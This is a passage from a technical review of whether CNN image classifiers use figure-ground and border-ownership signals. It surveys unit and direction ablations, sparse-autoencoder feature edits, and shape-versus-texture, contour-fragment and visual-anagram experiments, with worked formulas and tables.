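The other scenes gave similar results. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced its two-way accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Overall accuracy reflects little of this. With 365 equally common scenes, failing on every ski resort would lower it by at most 0.27 points. It actually fell by 0.7 points, so the 20 units must have helped with some other scenes too.

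This is strong evidence that the classifier uses these units, but it doesn't show that the classifier separates figure from ground. Snow, mountains and trees are mostly background, and a scene label often describes the background. The units are also at the top of the convolutional stack, well above the layers where boundary detectors appear.

### Does a selective unit matter more?

A natural way to choose units for removal is to take those with the clearest preferences. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They measured each unit's preference for one class with an index of the same form as the one for border ownership:

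selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average response to its preferred class and μ_rest is its average response to all other classes.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In a smaller convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), removing more selective units tended to do less damage. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was −0.43, and most of it came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or the images that excite them most, may be misleading.

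The result in early layers is not very surprising, because a unit that responds to vertical edges helps with recognising nearly everything. It should therefore have low class selectivity, and removing it should reduce accuracy substantially. Morcos and colleagues note that they tested selectivity for classes, not for features. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that a 2018 study by Ukita tested selectivity for edge orientation, and found that removing strongly orientation-selective units reduced accuracy more than removing weakly selective ones. This suggests that classifiers depend on oriented edges, though the edges could be anywhere in the image.

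Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that Morcos and colleagues had looked at the wrong measure. In an AlexNet trained on places, removing one conv5 unit that responds to beds reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. For more than half of the conv5 units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing units with a stronger class preference tended to cause a larger drop in the worst-affected class.

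The largest drop in accuracy among 365 classes will be partly due to chance, since each class had only 200 test images. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with random mixtures of units, for which chance would inflate the largest drop equally. Removing a mixture reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class less than removing a single unit did. The two studies are compatible, because removing a selective unit may greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average.

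The selectivity score also depends on the measure used. Suppose a unit's response is 10 to one in ten dog images and 0 to every other image. Its average response is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, so a measure that compares these averages gives it the maximum selectivity of 1, even though it misses 90% of dogs. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) found in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that even the most selective units in AlexNet missed many images of their preferred class, responded to many images of other classes, or both.

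A strong response also doesn't reliably indicate what the later layers use. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) selected channels in ResNet-50 by their contribution to the output instead of their activation, and fewer channels then had to be removed before the network completely failed to recognize a class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the black widow spider class and left other classes largely unaffected. Choosing figure-ground units only by their responses to drawings could therefore pick units that contribute little to the label.

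Leavitt and Morcos raise two objections to removing single units. Several units may carry the same information, so removing any one of them has little effect. Removing a unit also can't show whether the network needed to learn the property that unit represents, because the other weights developed with the unit in place.

Leavitt and Morcos instead added a term to the training objective that penalised class selectivity in every unit. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, this reduced average selectivity by a factor of about 20 and accuracy by only 2 points. In a ResNet18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2 points. Penalising the border-ownership index in the same way could test whether a classifier needs border-ownership units. If accuracy did not fall, though, the signal might have moved into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos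 checked for this with class selectivity and found that it had fallen in combinations too.

### Removing a direction

If a figure-ground signal is spread over a layer, researchers have to remove a direction instead of a unit. Let a be the list of the units' responses at one position and u a direction of length 1. The product a · u measures how much of the pattern is present, and subtracting that amount removes it:

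a′ = a − (a · u)u

The direction usually comes from a probe. If the probe's weights are (3, 0, 4), their length is 5, and dividing by it gives u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). For a = (3, 1, 2),

a · u = 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4

a′ = (3, 1, 2) − 3.4 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.96, 1, −0.72)

The result has no activity along u, since 0.6 × 0.96 − 0.8 × 0.72 = 0. The probe's output is now the same for every image, while activity at right angles to u is unchanged. Switching off a single unit is a special case of the same formula, and u = (1, 0, 0) gives (0, 1, 2).

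The third value is a problem because no unit can output −0.72 after a ReLU, so the next layer receives an input that it never saw in training. A weight that used to excite a later unit now inhibits it, and any errors may come from that instead of from the missing information. Setting the value to zero avoids the negative input but brings back some of the signal, because the list becomes (0.96, 1, 0), whose product with u is about 0.58.

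Removing one direction may also leave some of the information in place. If other units carry a copy of the signal, a probe trained after the removal could still detect it, and later layers could use it.

### What to put in its place

Instead of removing the activity along u, researchers can replace it with the average over many images, m:

a′ = a + (m − a · u)u

With m = 2.5, the example becomes (2.46, 1, 1.28), which a ReLU layer could produce. With m = 0.5, it becomes (1.26, 1, −0.32), which a ReLU layer could not produce because the last value is negative. Using the average therefore helps but doesn't guarantee a result the layer could produce.

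In networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues found that accuracy fell faster when they fixed individual units at their average response for each position than when they set them to zero. This may be because units often output zero after a ReLU but rarely respond faintly at every position at once.

A replacement can also come from another image. If b is the list of responses to the other image, then

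a′ = a + (b · u − a · u)u

For b = (1, 2, 3), the product b · u is 3, and the edited list is (2.76, 1, 1.68). Such a swap lets us predict a specific change, not just that something should go wrong. If u signals which side the object is on, and b comes from an image with the object on the other side, later layers that use the signal should behave as though the object had moved.

*From Edges to Depth* (2026) applied both methods to a direction that a probe had learned for depth in a vision transformer. It removed the direction with the formula above and did the same with 10 random directions. It also swapped the depth component between images in 20 pairs with very different depths, leaving the other 767 dimensions unchanged. A transformer's activations can normally be negative, so the ReLU problem doesn't arise in the same form.

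Random directions are a necessary but weak control. In a layer with 768 dimensions, a random direction accounts on average for 1/768 of the variation in activity, or about 0.13%. A probe's direction may account for far more, and removing it could then do more damage just because it changes the activity more.

*Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) has a better control. In a model that makes images by predicting and removing noise, it replaced activity with its average along two directions that encode the camera's viewing direction. As a control, it did the same for six other directions that together accounted for at least as much variation. Replacing the two made the viewing direction much harder to read from later layers. Those layers still encoded it nearly as well as before when the six were replaced, even though this changed the model's output almost four times as much. A large effect on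 the output is therefore weak evidence that an edit removed the intended information.

### Editing learned features

Recent work mostly edits the features that sparse autoencoders learn. The most relevant example is *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), because its model is a convolutional classifier, ConvNeXt-Tiny, trained to name 70 families of aircraft. Sharma trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the final stage and picked eight that seemed to respond to parts such as landing gear, cockpits and rows of windows. For each feature, Sharma used the 50 image patches that activated it most.

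Switching a feature off means setting its strength to zero and rebuilding the layer's activity from the remaining features. Rebuilding itself causes small errors, so Sharma measured every effect against a version rebuilt with every feature left on. For comparison, Sharma also blurred parts of the photographs. The table gives the average fall in the correct class's pre-softmax score and how often the predicted class changed.

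| Change | Fall in score | Same change, chosen at random | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature off at one position | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0% |
| Feature off everywhere | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0% |
| One patch blurred | 0.478 | 0.080 | 1.5% |
| 3 by 3 patches blurred | 4.503 | 1.074 | 22.0% |

Just above this layer, the classifier averages all 49 positions, which helps explain why one position matters so little. Even switching a feature off at every position changed no predictions. Sharma attributes this to the evidence for a class being spread over many features and positions. This seems right, since blurring an engine removes its outline, its texture and everything else the network could use. Blurring also affects every layer, whereas switching off a feature affects only the last few steps.

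The random patches are an imperfect control for testing whether the classifier separates figure from ground. Sharma cropped each photograph to a box around the aircraft, but the boxes still contain a lot of sky. Some of the difference between chosen and random patches may therefore be due to the difference between aircraft and background.

Removing several features together has larger effects. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) found that zeroing the most active features in a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, or reversing their sign sharply reduced accuracy. But these features make up much of the layer's activity, so the result doesn't show what any one of them means.

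Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, look at the effect of an edit in an image instead of a class score. They used two vision transformers, DINOv3-L/16 and SigLIP 2-L/16, and no convolutional network. If z is a feature's strength in one patch, d its direction and h the patch's activity, the edited activity is

h′ = h + (γ − 1)zd

Setting γ to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it. The formula takes the original activity and adds only the change, which avoids the errors of rebuilding the whole layer. A decoder then turns the edited activity into an image that shows what the feature adds. The photographs that activated one feature most strongly all showed pale tail feathers, and the feature could have represented the tail's pose or birds in flight. When Gu and colleagues strengthened it, the tail turned a brighter white and little else changed.

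To check whether such images help, they gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Terra different kinds of explanation for 1,000 features at a time. For each feature, it had to choose which of two similar photographs activated the feature more, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For DINOv3 on photographs of birds, accuracy was 66.3% with the photographs that activate a feature most. Adding the photographs that activate it least raised accuracy to 73.0%, and adding the edited images as well raised it to 74.8%. Adding the edited images to both sets of photographs improved accuracy in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, but the gain was small, and ordinary photographs with low activations helped more.

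The edits also often failed. When Gu and colleagues ran the edited images through the encoder again, the feature had moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. For features of the whole image, which they changed through groups of patch features, the figure was 87.0%. The decoder may have caused some failures, since it has to turn an unusual pattern of activity into a plausible image.

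This method could show whether a boundary feature sharpens an outline or makes one side look like an object, but the published test can't, because Gu and colleagues excluded features with more than 20% of their activation on the background.

A further difficulty is that the autoencoder's features depend partly on its random starting weights. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same layer of DINOv2 or SigLIP and matched their features by direction. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared the changes in the encoder's output:

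error = Σ‖δ_match − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

Here δ is the change from removing the original feature, and δ_match is the change from removing its match. Li accepted a pair if the error was at most 0.25, meaning that δ and δ_match differed by no more than half the size of δ. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the number of features. None passed when Li shuffled the matches. So a claim that a network relies on "the boundary feature" should hold for more than one autoencoder.

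### The test that claim 4 needs

Claim 4 is that the classifier's output depends on a signal that marks which side of an outline belongs to the object. The direct test is to remove that signal from an ordinary photo classifier and see whether errors rise most on cluttered backgrounds, where the signal should be most useful. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The ablation of border-ownership units in PredNet comes close, but PredNet predicts video frames and doesn't classify objects.

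The closest experiment on an ordinary classifier is by Islam and colleagues, who removed units from the last stage of a ResNet-50 and measured how well an already trained read-out could mark the object. Removing the 300 units most specific to shape lowered the score from 70.6% to 61.6%, and removing the 300 most specific to texture lowered it to 66.3%. Removing 300 units specific to neither lowered it to 62.9%, almost as much as removing the shape units. They scored the masks, not the network's labels, so the experiment shows how much the read-out depends on these units to mark the object, but not how the classifier uses them.

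*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) measured each channel's label by carrying the channel's activity back into a photograph of a Birman cat. It ranked the channels by how much of the result fell on the cat's tail. Removing the highest-ranked channels first did more damage to the network's recognition of Birman cats in other photographs. The same method could compare channels that concentrate on the figure with those that concentrate on the ground if it used the whole cat instead of the tail. But a channel that responds to fur would count as a figure channel even if it didn't mark which side of an edge is the cat.

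A full test of claim 4 would start by finding units, or a direction, that pass the border-ownership test with natural objects. InceptionV1's boundary detectors would not qualify, because they respond much the same whichever side the object is on. Removing them would test only the weaker claim that the classifier needs outlines.

The comparison also has to allow for the fact that cluttered photographs are harder to begin with. Almost any damage will probably cause more errors on them, since the network is less sure of its answers. The test therefore needs control units from the same layer with similar average activity and similar weights. These invented error rates show the calculation:

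| | Plain background | Cluttered background | Extra rise with clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 10% | 20% | |
| Control units removed | 12% | 24% | 4 − 2 = 2 points |
| Border-ownership units removed | 12% | 32% | 12 − 2 = 10 points |

Removing border-ownership units does 10 points more damage on cluttered images than on uncluttered ones. Removing any similar units would also do 2 points more damage on cluttered images, so the remaining 8 points are the evidence for claim 4.

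If the difference were close to zero, the classifier might still use the signal, because other units could carry it. Removing larger and larger groups would help to detect this. Reversing the signal would be more informative still. If m is the value of a · u halfway between "object on the left" and "object on the right", then

a′ = a − 2(a · u − m)u

turns one into the other by the same amount. A classifier that relies on the signal should then treat part of the background as the object, and its mistakes should tend towards whatever is there. If it looks only for fur, wheels or snow anywhere in the image, the labels should hardly change.

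## Changing the object, its texture or its background

Changing the photograph is much easier than editing a signal inside the network. An experimenter can move a dog from a lawn to a kitchen, change its texture or leave only its silhouette, and see whether the label changes. These tests bear on claim 4, that the classifier's answer depends on a signal for which side of an outline is the object. A classifier that uses this signal should still recognize the object against a new background, and should give more weight to texture inside the outline than outside it.

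However, altering a picture changes the activity in every layer, so a wrong label doesn't show which layers caused the error. The middle layers may have failed to separate the dog from the kitchen, or they may have separated the two, but the later layers didn't use that information.

### Objects on unlikely backgrounds

Seijdel, Tsakmakidis and colleagues (2020), in *Depth in convolutional neural networks solves scene segmentation*, tested whether deeper networks are better at ignoring the background. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 27 categories, and placed them on plain white, in scenes where they might belong, and in scenes where they wouldn't. Seven ResNets with 6 to 152 layers (the smallest without the shortcuts that define a ResNet) classified the pictures. Forty people did a similar task, seeing each picture for 32 milliseconds and then choosing one of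 the 27 categories.

People did best on white backgrounds, worse in matching scenes and worst in mismatched ones. The rank test comparing white backgrounds with matching scenes gave 741, the highest value possible for 38 people, so all 38 in the analysis must have done better on white.

The networks also did worst in mismatched scenes, but they did at least as well in matching scenes as on white backgrounds. The six-layer network did better in matching scenes than on white, so it must have been using the scene to help identify the object. The gap between matching and mismatched scenes was smaller in deeper networks. Seijdel and colleagues measured this gap on 38 sets of pictures, and their test statistic implies that a randomly chosen gap for the six-layer network would be larger than one for the 152-layer network about 98% of the time.

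Adding noise to one region at a time confirmed that the background affected accuracy. Noise on the object reduced accuracy modestly in matching scenes, where the background could still indicate the correct class, but severely in mismatched ones. Noise on a mismatched background improved accuracy.

Seijdel and colleagues also used the same grey-square test as Zeiler and Fergus, with this measure of the effect on the correct class's score:

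importance = (original score − score with the square) / original score

If covering a region with a grey square lowers the score from 20 to 15, that region has an importance of 0.25. Background pixels were less important in the deeper networks, as expected if those networks separate the object from its surroundings. But when the object was on a white background or in a matching scene, its own pixels were less important too. Deeper networks may therefore be less affected by a grey square anywhere in the image, which would partly explain the lower importance of background pixels.

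In a second experiment, the researchers trained ResNets with 6, 10, 18 and 34 layers, either on objects already cut out or on objects in their scenes. They repeated the training ten times for each. All four networks learned faster at first from the cut-out objects. This advantage lasted throughout training for the six-layer network but soon disappeared for the deeper ones. With enough layers, a network apparently gains little from having the background removed.

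Seijdel and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently deep network in effect performs scene segmentation, by selecting features that belong to the object and ignoring the rest. Selecting features in this way doesn't require the network to separate figure from ground. It could learn that fur is evidence for "dog" and that kitchen tiles are evidence for no class, then recognise a dog in a kitchen without working out which side of any edge belongs to the dog. The deeper networks also have more parameters and wider receptive fields, and either could help. The objects shown to the networks were large and central, so giving more weight to the centre of the image would produce much the same results as ignoring the background. The human participants saw smaller objects, each in one of nine positions.

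The researchers also tested whether feedback could have the same effect as added depth. Among three networks from the CORnet family, the difference in results between a single-pass design and one with recurrent connections and shortcuts was similar to the difference between networks with 6 and 18 layers. But the single-pass design was also shallower, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

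### Shape against texture

Another kind of test keeps an object's shape but gives it the wrong surface texture. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the idea came from studying noisy images. Robert Geirhos explained that noise leaves an object's shape mostly intact but quickly distorts the local structure, so a reliance on texture seemed the obvious explanation for networks' poor performance on noisy images.

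In a 2019 paper, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues tested people and ImageNet-trained networks on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. They made these "cue-conflict" pictures with neural style transfer, which repaints one image in the patterns of another. The networks tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. This finding, known as texture bias, became the dominant account of how these classifiers differ from human vision.

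The usual measure, as Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, describe it, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network's answer matches the shape in 20 of 100 pictures, the texture in 60 and neither in 20, its shape bias is 20/(20 + 60) = 25%. If further training reduces the texture answers to 20 and leaves the shape answers at 20, the shape bias rises to 50%, although the network recognises no more shapes than before.

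Real results show the same problem. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes a test of five leading networks on computer-made objects with the wrong texture and no shading to show their depth. The networks named the shape in 35% of trials and the texture in 27%, which gives a shape bias of about 56%. People whom the experimenters asked to name one or the other were right 87% of the time for shape and 56% for texture. The same formula gives 61% for them, close to the networks' figure, even though they recognised far more of the shapes. (The tasks differed, so this isn't a true shape bias for people.)

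*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modelled on the development of human vision raised shape bias by 106% to 165%, depending on the version, over a baseline trained on high-resolution images. Texture bias is therefore not a fixed property of such networks, though the percentages alone don't show how much of the change came from better recognition of shape.

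### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the cue-conflict test measures which cue a classifier follows when two disagree, when it should measure how much the classifier depends on each cue in an ordinary photograph. To see how these can differ, suppose a classifier adds up evidence for each label, with 3 points for a cat's shape and 4 for its fur, and some other label always gets 2 points by accident.

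| Picture | Points for "cat" | Points for the best rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 7 | 2 | cat |
| Texture removed | 3 | 2 | cat |
| Shape removed | 4 | 2 | cat |
| Cat's shape, elephant's texture | 3 | 4 (elephant) | elephant |

This classifier always chooses texture in a conflict, but it can do without texture when nothing contradicts the shape.

Burgert and colleagues also criticise how the pictures were made. The "texture" often included pieces of the second object's contour and silhouette, so a network that named the second object may have been responding to its local shape. The human participants answered using buttons that showed silhouettes of the categories, which may have encouraged them to attend to shape.

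Their third objection, the most relevant to figure and ground, is that style transfer repaints the whole image, so elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. If the cat fills 40% of the frame and the network sums evidence over all positions, the skin covers two and a half times as many positions as it would on the cat alone. Burgert and colleagues say this gives texture an unfair advantage, and it does if the aim is to compare cues. But a classifier that separated figure from ground should discount the skin outside the outline, so the objection holds only if these classifiers separate the two poorly. A more direct test would put elephant skin only inside the cat's outline in some pictures and only outside it in others. If the classifier answered "elephant" equally often for equal areas of skin, the outline would not be affecting which texture counts.

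For their own test, Burgert and colleagues used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges, and colour by converting the photographs to grey. They weakened shape by cutting each photograph into square patches and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid, with patches about 75 pixels wide, disrupts global shape, and a 6 by 6 grid, with patches about 37 pixels wide, also disrupts local shape. Twenty people saw the same photographs for 200 milliseconds each and chose from written category names. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

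| Viewer | Type | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | convolutional | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | convolutional | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | convolutional | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | convolutional | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
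| ViT | transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP ViT | transformer trained with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when the patches were small than when the texture was smooth. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased toward texture. The better-trained ResNet-50 has the same architecture but kept more than twice as much accuracy with small patches, so convolution alone doesn't explain the weakness. Neither does training alone, since EfficientNet and some other convolutional networks remained fragile.

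Patches 75 pixels wide preserve most of the information the basic ResNet-50 needs, but patches 37 pixels wide don't, so the network seems to rely on structures somewhere between these sizes, such as an ear, a wheel or a stretch of outline. This is roughly the scale of the receptive fields in InceptionV1's mixed3a and mixed3b (59 and 91 pixels), which fits the idea that middle layers provide the crucial features. But ResNet-50 is a different network, and shuffling a photograph also affects its later layers.

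The treatments also differ in strength. By the researchers' own measures, the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves only 18% of the shape. Some of the difference between 80% and 28% must come from this imbalance. Shuffling also adds ten straight seams across the photograph, and a boundary detector may respond to them as it would to outlines. A network could fail because of these false edges rather than the loss of real ones. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods never remove a cue completely and can introduce artefacts of this kind.

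They also weakened two cues at a time in several collections of photographs. Networks did best when only shape remained, worse with only texture and very badly with only colour. This supports their conclusion, though the same reservation about unequal strengths applies. The pattern differed for other kinds of image. Networks trained on aerial photographs relied heavily on texture, presumably because fields and residential areas have a characteristic surface but no typical outline.

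The two studies disagree less about what the networks do than their titles suggest. One counts a patch of fur with the curve of a paw in it as texture when the patch comes from the second image in style transfer. The other counts the same kind of patch as local shape when a 6 by 6 grid cuts through it. Both results fit a classifier that adds up evidence from many small regions. The term "texture bias" is still in use despite the challenge, and *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes deep networks as more texture-biased than people.

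### Outlines in pieces

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers can assemble local shape into an object by removing everything except fragments of contour. They extracted the contours from photographs of 48 everyday objects in 12 categories, without backgrounds, and replaced them with separate dots or short line segments. They varied the number of these elements from 12% to 100% of the most that would fit without overlapping.

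Fifty people took part, in two groups, and saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The researchers tested 1,038 networks in total. Where a network gave scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they converted these into the 12 categories. They also trained a linear read-out on each network's last hidden layer, using 120 other fragmented pictures at each level. Their fitted curves give approximately these accuracies, where guessing would give 8%:

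| Elements present | People | Pretrained networks, own class scores | Pretrained networks, new read-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 7% | 25% |
| 35% | 52% | 11% | 35% |
| 100% | 83% | 15% | 44% |

Most networks recognised the ordinary photographs and the unbroken contours about as well as people did, so they don't need texture to recognise an object if its lines are continuous. When the lines had gaps, their class scores were hardly better than guessing. One possible reason is that each fragment has two ends, so units that respond to line endings may respond to a broken outline as they would to a collection of small separate things.

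The new read-out did much better than the networks' own scores, so the last hidden layer contained information about the fragmented objects that the original classifier didn't use effectively. But the read-out was trained on fragmented pictures and still reached only about half of human accuracy when all the elements were present.

Both people and networks did better with line segments than with dots. The direction of each segment helped them, as one would expect of networks with line and curve detectors. In the networks, this advantage grew with the number of training images, which was also the best predictor of accuracy on the task (a correlation of 0.81) and mattered more than architecture. GPT-4o, a large model that handles both text and images, came close to human performance.

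About half of the 1,038 networks were convolutional, including 179 ResNets and 30 AlexNets, but the averages combine them with vision transformers. Doshi (2025), in *PLOS Computational Biology*, looked specifically at convolutional networks and found that ordinary single-pass ones trained to recognise objects didn't show human-like contour integration, although further training on the task could produce it. The architecture can therefore support contour integration, but classification doesn't seem to require it.

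Lonnqvist and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Funke and colleagues that is closer to the figure-ground question. Funke and colleagues further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on drawings of open and closed contours. A closed contour can surround a figure because, unlike an open one, it separates the areas on its two sides. The network did well on drawings like those in its training set and very badly on others, so it had probably learned some local sign of closure that the training drawings happened to share.

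### Silhouettes filled with crosses

In a study published in *iScience* in September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks. According to cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became solid black silhouettes, with a continuous outline and no surface detail. Others showed a texture such as fur without any contour. Still others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserved the internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

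No network reproduced the full pattern of human results. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended only on overall shape. EFE's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos* quotes He as saying that the human ability to use global shape is still unmatched.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People could still name the objects easily, but most networks failed. According to cash.ch, they labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail.

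These are reasonable names for the filling. A classifier can only output labels from its list, and a cat made of crosses may well contain more evidence for chain mail than for a cat. Still, unlike with cue-conflict pictures, extra texture in the background can't explain the result, because the crosses are inside the outline. The classifiers presumably located the crosses easily, but the shape of the region that the crosses filled had little effect on their output.

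The networks varied widely in design, but the published accounts compare them by training, not by whether they were convolutional networks or transformers. Networks trained on images together with text were more human-like overall than ordinary image classifiers, but not when the overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue.

Silhouettes are a strict test of shape recognition but not of figure-ground separation. The object is black and the background is white, so a brightness threshold would separate the two perfectly. A network can separate them this way and still fail to recognise the cat. Whether it recognises the cat is therefore not evidence for or against claim 3 (a signal for which side is the object).

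### The same pieces in another arrangement

In *Local Features and Global Shape Information in Object Classification*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2020) proposed that convolutional networks respond to local features of a contour but have no access to an object's global shape. Baker and Elder (2022) tested this with animal silhouettes in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*. They cut each silhouette across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, which preserves most local curves but disrupts the overall arrangement. They concluded that the networks lacked the human sensitivity to how the parts fit together.

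Flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes very little, however. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square patches that can be arranged to form either of two objects, such as a wolf or an elephant. The colours, textures and pieces of contour within the patches are the same in both arrangements.

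A network scores a point only if it recognises both objects in a pair. With nine possible categories, guessing would succeed on about 1% of pairs (1 in 81). A classifier that only added up evidence from the patches would give the same answer for both arrangements and score zero. A network that named each picture correctly half of the time, independently, would score 25%.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks. The highest scores came from transformers trained either without labels or to match images with text. In convolutional networks, training on repainted images raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the anagram score. A network that gives more shape answers in cue-conflict tests therefore hasn't necessarily learned how an object's parts fit together.

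BagNet, a convolutional network designed with small receptive fields, performed near chance. This is a useful control because some of its receptive fields cross the seams between patches, so BagNet should have done better if the seams were enough to determine the answer.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs predicted the anagram score poorly. ViT-B/16, a transformer trained on labels, classified 76.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly and scored 23.6% on the anagrams. A version of SigLIP, trained on images and text, classified 75.0% of the photographs correctly but scored 77.8% on the anagrams. Evidently a network can classify photographs well even if it is not very sensitive to how an object's parts are arranged. Networks with higher anagram scores also tended to rely more on the foreground than on the background, but a correlation across such different networks can't establish that one causes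 the other.

Convolutional classifiers could still use outlines. For example, one unit might respond to a pointed ear with fur below it, and another to a rounded paw with fur above it. If each responds only when the fur is on the correct side of the edge, together they carry some information about which side is the object. If later layers just add the two responses, reversing the sides could change the label, but moving the paw above the ear would not. Such a network would satisfy a local form of claim 4 and still fail the anagram test. This arrangement would also fit ResNet-50's sensitivity to small shuffled patches.

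To find where a network processes the arrangement, Doshi and colleagues restricted which image patches could exchange information, one layer at a time, in DINOv2-B/14, a transformer that scored 61.1%. When each patch could use only its neighbours within one or two steps, the anagram score fell sharply, most of all when the restriction was applied in the middle layers. Restricting each patch to more distant ones made little difference. The restriction to close neighbours lowered the score less in ViT-B/16, which had already shown little sensitivity to the arrangement.
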